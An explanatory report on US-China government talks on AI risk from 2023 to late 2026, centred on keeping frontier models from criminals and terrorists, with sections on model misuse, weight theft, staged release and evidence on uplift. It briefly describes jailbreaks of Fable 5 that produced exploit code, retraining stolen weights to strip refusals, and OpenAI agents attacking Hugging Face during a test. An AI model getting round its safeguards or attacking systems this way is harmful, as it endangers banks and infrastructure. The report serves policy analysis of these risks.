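# US-China government talks on AI safety and on keeping capable models from non-state actors

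## What the two governments have agreed, from 2023 to December 2026

US and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva in May 2024, but held no second round of talks for two years. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping revived the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. During the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the talks a particular purpose, which was to keep the most capable AI models away from non-state actors. In September 2026 the two presidents set up a standing dialogue and agreed to open a channel through which either government can tell the other about a serious AI incident.

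A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label as better ones appear. A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government. Diplomats sometimes use the term for companies and charities too, but in the US-China talks it chiefly means criminals, terrorists and ransomware gangs, who lock a victim's computers and demand payment to unlock them.

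Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. In an intergovernmental dialogue, or Track 1, officials speak for their governments. In a Track 2 dialogue, scholars, former officials or people from companies can try out ideas but cannot commit a government to anything. The Geneva round and the summits of 2026 were all Track 1.

Most of what outsiders know about these meetings comes from readouts. A readout is one government's account of a meeting, which the other government has not signed. A joint statement is stronger evidence because both governments have accepted every word. A minister's remark on television is weaker evidence than either, but some of the best-known claims about the US-China talks are based only on television interviews.

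### Geneva, Lima and the lapse

The dialogue goes back to November 2023, when President Joe Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI risk. Officials met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024.

The make-up of the delegations gives some idea of what each government wanted from the Geneva meeting. According to a later newsletter article, Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the US side and brought senior officials who work on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which manages relations with the United States and does not usually negotiate on AI, led the Chinese side, supported by the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission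 and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs concludes that the Chinese government treated the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while the US government wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The list of departments is weak evidence for that conclusion, because foreign ministries often lead talks with other countries, and four technical agencies are a lot to bring to a meeting meant only to improve relations.

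Each government then published its own readout, with complaints about the other. US officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. They gave no details, though Geopolitechs takes the complaint to refer to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. China complained about what it called US "restrictions and repression" in AI, above all the export controls on advanced chips, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The Chinese delegation also argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules on AI, which the US delegation did not endorse.

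The two sides agreed that AI brings both opportunities and risks, and they repeated their commitment to what the presidents had settled near San Francisco. The US side called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese side called them "in-depth, professional and constructive". They issued no joint statement and announced no project, no rules and no date for another meeting. This is unremarkable for a first meeting, but it meant that when the talks lapsed, neither government had any written commitments from them to keep.

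Biden and Xi made the most specific commitment on AI of the whole period in November 2024, at their last meeting as presidents, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced afterwards that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries had confirmed, at the level of leaders and in formal language, that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. The commitment covers only that decision, and leaves out conventional weapons as well as the warning and targeting systems that inform the people who decide. It also includes no procedure for either side to check the other's compliance.

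The officials' dialogue stopped after its first round. The two governments had agreed to hold a second, according to the headline of an earlier Geopolitechs article. Many observers expected the United States to restart the talks after Trump returned to office in January 2025, but his administration showed little enthusiasm. When the two governments did negotiate about AI, they discussed chips and computing power.

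### The Beijing summit of May 2026

At least part of what changed in the spring of 2026 was the arrival of Mythos, a model built by the US company Anthropic that proved very good at finding security flaws in software. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that Mythos had exposed major vulnerabilities and that banks were making urgent repairs to their networks. Officials feared that criminal or terrorist organisations would use it to disrupt markets and the financial system. The US Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to fix the flaws and planned to do the same with smaller ones. This probably explains why the Treasury secretary, rather than a diplomat or a security official, became the main US voice on AI talks with China.

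In a CNBC interview on 14 May 2026, two years after the Geneva round, Bessent said the "two A.I. superpowers" were going to start talking. He said they would set up "a protocol" on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

It is hard to know how much to infer from these words. In diplomacy, a "protocol" is often a binding text attached to a treaty, but Bessent seems to have meant only an agreed way of doing things. The word does not reappear in the AI passages that the two governments published in September. "Get ahold of" is also vague. It could refer to a gang stealing a copy of a model or using one that a company offers to the public, and preventing each would require different measures.

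Bessent also told CNBC that the Chinese were willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that there would probably be no such discussions if China were leading. A Chinese negotiator would be unlikely to give the same reason. Bessent said the plan was to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the models and then spread them to the world. That sounds more like a standard for others to adopt than one the two governments would develop together.

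Trump was less definite when Fox News asked him whether the two countries might agree on guardrails. He said that they had talked about it, that it was "a little hard" to do while they were competing, and that "we want to have some guardrails".

The official US account of the summit, a White House fact sheet dated 17 May and titled *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers Iran, North Korea, two new boards for trade and investment, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry.

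The Chinese government confirmed the dialogue two days later, on 19 May. In answer to a reporter's question at the daily briefing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two heads of state had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo said that the two countries needed to work together to promote the development of AI and improve its governance, but did not give the dialogue's topics, date, place or level of officials. The US government had by then said what the dialogue was for, but had put nothing in writing.

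### New York and Washington, September 2026

Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue. In a preview of Xi's state visit to Washington, Asia Times expected the main agenda items to be the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property.

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for preparatory talks. Bessent afterwards told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News in *Bessent* (2026). Bessent wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and said that the two leading AI powers should move from opacity towards more transparency, as they would with any cross-border activity. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the accompanying economic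 and trade consultations candid, in-depth and constructive, but, as ABC News noted, Xinhua gave no specifics on AI.

Security officials and diplomats led the 2024 talks in Geneva. In 2026 AI was handled alongside tariffs by the US Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice premier, who were already meeting regularly about trade. This gave AI a place in their regular meetings, but it also tied the subject to a trade negotiation that could fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

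Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of the technology, according to the Chinese readout described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives a slightly different English version, in which the two countries would "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

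The two governments then published written texts, the first since the talks had resumed. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted its passage on AI. The Chinese side published its list the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI in the two governments' texts match almost word for word.

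| | The White House, as Yonhap quoted it | The Chinese list, in Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
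| Incidents | Agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments published the same three sentences separately, so officials must have drafted them together. That makes this passage the firmest text on AI the two sides have produced since Lima.

The most visible difference is the name. The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House reported that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list, published a day later, uses "AI" throughout. The difference doesn't affect policy, but it is a small reason for caution when one government's readout reports a shared decision.

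The difference between "by November" and "in November" matters a little more, because the US wording allows for an earlier meeting. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the governments considered one to have already happened. The New York talks of 20 September are the most likely candidate.

The dialogue commits each side to exchange views, but the passage names no lead agency and lists no topics. The governments had agreed to build the channel, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what each side would tell the other. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between joint drug investigations and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. A separate undertaking by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum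 on crisis communication appears below the eight items, and nothing in the wording connects it to AI.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued working-level contacts as a way to keep problems from growing. One of them, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy. On 28 September the Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

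### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest US description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the United States expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Bessent also warned the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

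Testing before release was a new subject, absent from both September passages and more concrete than "risks and benefits". But Bessent presented it as a US expectation, and China's September text contains nothing corresponding to it. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the Treasury's text of the speech, lists the incident channel among the things the two sides still expected to establish. Each nation would use the channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models.

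Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the end of the APEC summit and three days after the US government tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump nevertheless told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", though they had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary by the aggregator BigGo Finance. Its headline describes an agreement on guardrails, but Trump described only a shared opinion that some guardrails would be good.

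Back in Washington, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the major achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Taken literally, this goes far beyond the 2024 Lima commitment, which covers the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover every military decision in which AI plays a part, from choosing a target to routing supplies.

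Neither government has published a text of the military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how it would work. The closest wording from the Chinese side is a general phrase, "always under human control", which Stan put at the head of a September report on Xi's talks with Trump in Washington. Xi may have repeated the phrase in Shenzhen and Bessent may have described it in military terms, or the leaders may have discussed weapons and chosen not to write anything down. Until one of the governments publishes something, the agreement rests on a US minister's description of a private conversation, and it is a weaker commitment than the nuclear one, though it sounds broader.

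It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate session. ABC News had understood the September texts to mean an AI-specific dialogue, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) called it the "next round", which suggests a meeting of officials. But Yonhap took the exchange to be the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent's speech fits the second reading better, since he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, and the agreements that he and Trump reported afterwards were between the leaders. If the leaders' conversation was the November exchange, the standing dialogue had yet to hold a working session of specialists under its new name.

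Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records another decision from Shenzhen, to draw up an action plan for what the two governments call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". As of 5 December 2026, a fourth leaders' meeting of the year was due later that month, when the United States was to host the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami. In November Bessent spoke of the meeting as settled. The Chinese list from September is slightly less definite, recording that the two heads of state "intend" to attend each other's summits.

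### Who has named non-state actors

Keeping models from non-state actors, which Bessent announced as an aim in May, is a US government aim stated only in spoken remarks. The White House fact sheet on the Beijing summit doesn't mention AI, and the AI passage of the September fact sheet doesn't mention non-state actors, criminals or terrorists. In reports of his November speech, Bessent lists testing, human judgment, shared risks and incident alerts. Keeping models from criminals could fit under "shared risks", and it was presumably part of what he meant by "common threats" in New York, but he stated it explicitly only in the CNBC interview.

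On the Chinese side, the Geneva readout of 2024, Guo's statement of 19 May 2026 and the eight-point list of 26 September do not mention Bessent's aim of keeping capable models from non-state actors. Xi's sentence about guarding together against misuse or malicious use comes closest, but it does not specify whose misuse. It could apply to a government as well as a ransomware gang, and US officials had complained in Geneva of misuse by China itself. American readers can therefore find Bessent's aim in the sentence, while Chinese officials can still truthfully say that China has never agreed to that aim.

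The omission is more significant because the same Chinese list mentions criminals in another field. According to its sixth item, the two countries' drug and law enforcement agencies had recently solved several cases together and caught dozens of suspects. The Chinese government is evidently willing to put cooperation with the United States against private wrongdoers in writing, but on AI it has so far written only of risks, benefits and incidents.

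## How capable models reach non-state actors, and what governments can do about it

A criminal or terrorist group can use a frontier model through an account with the company that runs it, steal a copy, or download a copy that the developer has published. Possession of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, matters most because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without going through its developer.

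### Misuse through an account

Most people use frontier models as hosted services, sending requests to a model whose weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or a cloud company. A criminal can get access by opening an ordinary account or stealing someone else's login. The security company VulnCheck saw signs of such theft in the first half of 2026, when attackers broke into decoy servers running LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications. The attackers collected login credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*).

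The developer has the most ways to stop this kind of misuse. It can check who its customers are and limit the riskiest abilities to those it has vetted. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and search stored conversations for patterns of misuse. Many developers also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look harmful.

None of these measures is reliable alone. Users can "jailbreak" a model by wording a request so that the safeguards miss it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), probably no model can be made fully jailbreak-proof. Identity checks have limits too. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

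Cloud providers can also restrict a model to approved organisations. Governments can test models before release and prosecute people who misuse them. A country can do most of this alone for models built by its own companies, because an American developer, for example, can close an account wherever the user lives. But a criminal turned away by an American service can try a Chinese one, so the value of the United States acting alone depends on how far its best models are ahead of China's.

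### Theft of weights

An outsider could break into a developer's network and copy the model's weights, or an employee with access could take them. Either would gain more than a criminal with an account does, because the classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's servers. A thief with some skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the stolen copy.

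Developers can guard against theft by limiting which staff can reach a model's weights, vetting those people and watching for large transfers of data. Cloud companies share responsibility for these protections when models run on their machines. Models could also leak through government testers, so the US executive order of June 2026 on early government access calls for protection against hacking and disloyal insiders.

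Export controls are less useful against theft, because thieves ignore licensing requirements. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the US control list, but Trump rescinded the rule after returning to office (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Each government can protect its own laboratories without the other's help, and already has a reason to, because it fears the other's spies. But a model stolen in one country could soon be used against banks in both, so each also has an interest in how well the other guards its weights. This is hard to discuss. American concern about Chinese hacking and theft of intellectual property makes AI-enabled cyber operations a particularly sensitive subject, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An American official who explained in detail how US companies protect their models might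 also help Chinese spies steal them.

### Download of published weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, run and alter. A criminal who downloads the model doesn't need an account to use it, so the developer can't check who they are or monitor what they do with it. A platform that hosts the files can take them down later, but people who have already downloaded them keep their copies.

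Developers and governments therefore need to act before publication. The developer can test the model for dangerous abilities (a pre-release evaluation) and withhold the weights if the results are bad. A government can require the test or forbid publication. Neither the United States nor China can close this route alone, because a model published in either country is available in both, and the strongest open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese.

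### Mythos and staged access

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about five weeks before the Beijing summit. According to Quartz (2026), the company said the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own, better than all but the most skilled human researchers. It had already found thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker.

The ability to find flaws serves both defence and attack, since a bank can use it to repair its systems and a thief can use it to break into them. In the CNBC interview that introduced the aim of keeping capable models from non-state actors, Bessent also said he expected similar "step function" gains in models from Google and OpenAI, as Lawder reported. The US government was thus preparing for several companies to have this ability, and it had little reason to think all of them would be American for long. That probably explains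 why a flaw-finding program became a subject for a summit with China.

Anthropic released the model in stages to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It first gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. The company also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. Amazon's cloud business offered the model in one US region to organisations on an approved list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

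On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers that block hacking requests and sensitive questions about biology. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to vetted partners. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. According to Quartz (2026), none of them found a "universal" jailbreak that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

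Anthropic still keeps the two forms separate. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2, the November 2026 version, through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, the company keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. The price has fallen since April from $25 to $8 per million input tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word), so cost is less of a barrier.

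Staged release works only if people who are not on the access list are kept out. FeedBagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on a news aggregator, links to a report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos. This is weak evidence, but stolen logins are common enough to make the report plausible. Even a perfectly enforced list only delays wider access, and Anthropic itself decided how long the delay would be for Mythos.

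### What the US government does

The main US rule is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026). It instructs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

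Two other parts concern non-state actors. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, which gave Bessent's department a standing role in dealing with the problem that Mythos had exposed. The Attorney General is to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The US government has therefore named criminals in a domestic text on AI, though not in the September text with China.

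The classified test covers only hacking, so a model that was weak at hacking but dangerous in biology could fall below the threshold. Other agencies test for some of the other dangers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Asia Society analysis. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for help with nuclear and radiological weapons since April 2024.

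On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much less targeted step. It told Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work. It said every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the US government was denying foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

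The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably relied on its general export regulations, which treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A model's weights fit the regulations best, but users of a hosted model never receive them. The government could also argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds it far from clear that using a model from abroad counts as an export, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access.

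Whatever its legal basis, a ban by nationality is a poor way to stop criminals. As written, this one would have let an American ransomware gang keep using Fable 5. It also covered cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted, so they would have lost access.

The government soon relaxed the ban. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let listed trusted organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier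 access to important new models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The administration cleared the model for wide release in July. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but it did not publish the text. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The think tank is a firm critic of Trump, but the events of June support its point, since a company that had watched the government shut down a competitor's product would find it hard to refuse a government request.

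Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices on testing models before release. But the US hacking test is classified and the framework around it is unpublished, so American officials would have to decide how much of either they could describe to China.

### What the Chinese government does

China requires companies to register public generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and developers of large language models must also pass a security assessment. The Asia Society analysis calls this system the primary clearance mechanism for such services. The CAC works on it with the national computer emergency team and with bodies linked to the industry and public security ministries.

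On paper, this system is stricter than the voluntary US arrangement. But the CAC mainly handles online information, public opinion and data security, and its director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. Its review may catch a chatbot that gives forbidden political answers but miss one that is unusually good at hacking. The system also deals with services, and registering a service in China gives the CAC no control over what people abroad do with published weights that they run on their own machines.

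China's newest national safety framework, version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, comes closer to the American concern. China's cybersecurity standards committee and the emergency team issued it in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. It covers the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. It also introduces a system for grading risks. Chinese officials had therefore acknowledged in writing the dangers of misuse eight months before the Beijing summit, though their public statements on the dialogue barely mention them.

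The framework is guidance, and China has no agency with both a mandate to evaluate frontier models and the power to act on the results. Some research institutes can test models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, published its own framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. The Asia Society analysis finds a similar split between expertise and authority in Washington, where CAISI can test models but cannot stop a release.

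### Evidence from a biology laboratory

How much these controls matter depends on "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on uplift in biology. In it, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory to work on tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that researchers commonly handle in gene therapy.

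Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best available in mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The instructions gave participants only the goals, and nobody taught them the techniques.

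Few people in either group finished the three core tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five without it (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference to the main result. AI users did better on some parts. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62.

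Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the researchers' suggestion that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. The models also often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences.

The main result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who can tell when a model is wrong. The organisers supplied equipment and materials that a terrorist group would have to obtain.

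Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Anthropic, for instance, reports that Mythos 5.2 scores 85.1% on a protein-design test. But a high score may not mean that a model would help novices much, since the models in the trial had done well on biology tests and still helped novices only a little. Finding out how much current models help would take a new trial.

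### Evidence from software flaws

The evidence on hacking is more recent and covers far more cases, but it comes from counts rather than an experiment. Security organisations record publicly known software flaws in a shared catalogue. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reported that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Anthropic's Mythos directly accounts for little of the increase, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's entries. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes some of the growth to other causes, such as organisations clearing old backlogs.

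Attackers have used few of these flaws. VulnCheck put the share at 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, and it has since stayed at about that level. Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI and confirmed attacks on 14 (1.3%), which suggests AI-found flaws attract attackers no more than others do. Garrity concludes that the danger is real but modest so far, and that the evidence does not yet justify the publicity.

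A steady share can still mean a growing problem, because 1.4% of a much larger total is more flaws. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year in which published flaws rose 105%. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is a monthly pace about two-thirds higher. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly to study published patches and work out how to attack machines that don't yet have them. If so, fast patching would do as much good as keeping models away from criminals. VulnCheck found that the typical delay between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80.

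These counts do not separate criminals from government hackers, and most do not record whether the attacker used AI. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 also cover a period when few attackers had a model of Fable 5's class, because the public could use it for only three days, from its release on 9 June until the shutdown. The low rate of exploitation could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that staged access was working. The November figures include several months of public access to Fable with its safeguards on, but attacks on flaws published that autumn may take months to be discovered.

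### Documented criminal use

Developers and security teams also publish reports on the misuse they detect. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, described a criminal group that had a working exploit for a zero-day flaw. Google believed the group had developed the exploit with AI, and said it had not identified such a case before. The group had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google's discovery may have prevented the attack, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*.

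The case is direct evidence that criminals were trying to do what Bessent feared at roughly the time he raised it in Beijing. However, Google inferred that AI had helped, and it sells defences against such attacks. The case is also not evidence about terrorism. No criminal was behind the year's best-known break-in by AI, in which OpenAI's own agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test.

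Threat reports can show that a kind of misuse happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because they include only the people who got caught. They also over-represent misuse of hosted models, because the developer can review a suspect's conversations. A gang that runs a downloaded or stolen model on its own machines leaves the developer no such record, and investigators may learn of the misuse only from the attack.

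## The case for narrow talks on threats both countries share

A ransomware gang could use an American or a Chinese AI model to attack a bank in New York or Shanghai. Many policy researchers, most of them American, think this gives the two governments enough reason to talk, however little they trust each other. These researchers want officials to begin with a few technical problems, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and to leave political values, chips and military advantage to other meetings.

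Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made this case shortly before the Beijing summit in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview with his colleague Hass. He said that AI could help terrorists and criminal networks attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons, and that both countries are potential targets. The two countries also build the most advanced models, so they are the best placed to act. Chan thought this would not require "broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests".

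The case for narrow talks depends on four conditions. Each government must see the same groups as a threat and be unable to deal with them alone. The two must be able to discuss the threat without their larger disputes taking over the meeting. They also need something to exchange that is useful to the other side but doesn't help it build weapons or better models.

### What the proposals contain

The idea of narrow talks is older than the 2026 talks. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written between the November 2023 agreement and the Geneva meeting, warned that "AI" could mean anything from self-driving cars to chatbots, and that officials who failed to pick specific topics risked a "ritual airing of grievances". It suggested three areas: military uses of AI, safe ways to share data on problems such as disease, and compatible labels for AI-generated content. It advised both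 sides to leave out US chip controls and Chinese domestic surveillance.

The advice has held up fairly well, since both governments aired such grievances in Geneva. The roadmap also proposed an early agreement that only humans should decide to launch nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi affirmed something close to that in Lima. But that success concerned military AI, which most of the narrow proposals of 2026 leave out.

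In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies. The experts would discuss how models could help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or damage critical infrastructure through errors such as defective code. Each side would describe how it tests for and reduces these risks, without offering concessions. The agenda would exclude chip controls, limits on open-weight models and Chinese access to US models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the company's Mythos model.

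Chan's plan goes a little further. The two governments would agree on non-binding guidelines for releasing frontier models, including restrictions on help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. They would also open an emergency hotline and share limited information about attempts to misuse models, such as the prompts people used, their apparent aims and the kind of group they belonged to. At an event in October, Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing" about incidents, some of it from public sources, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. At the same event, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need.

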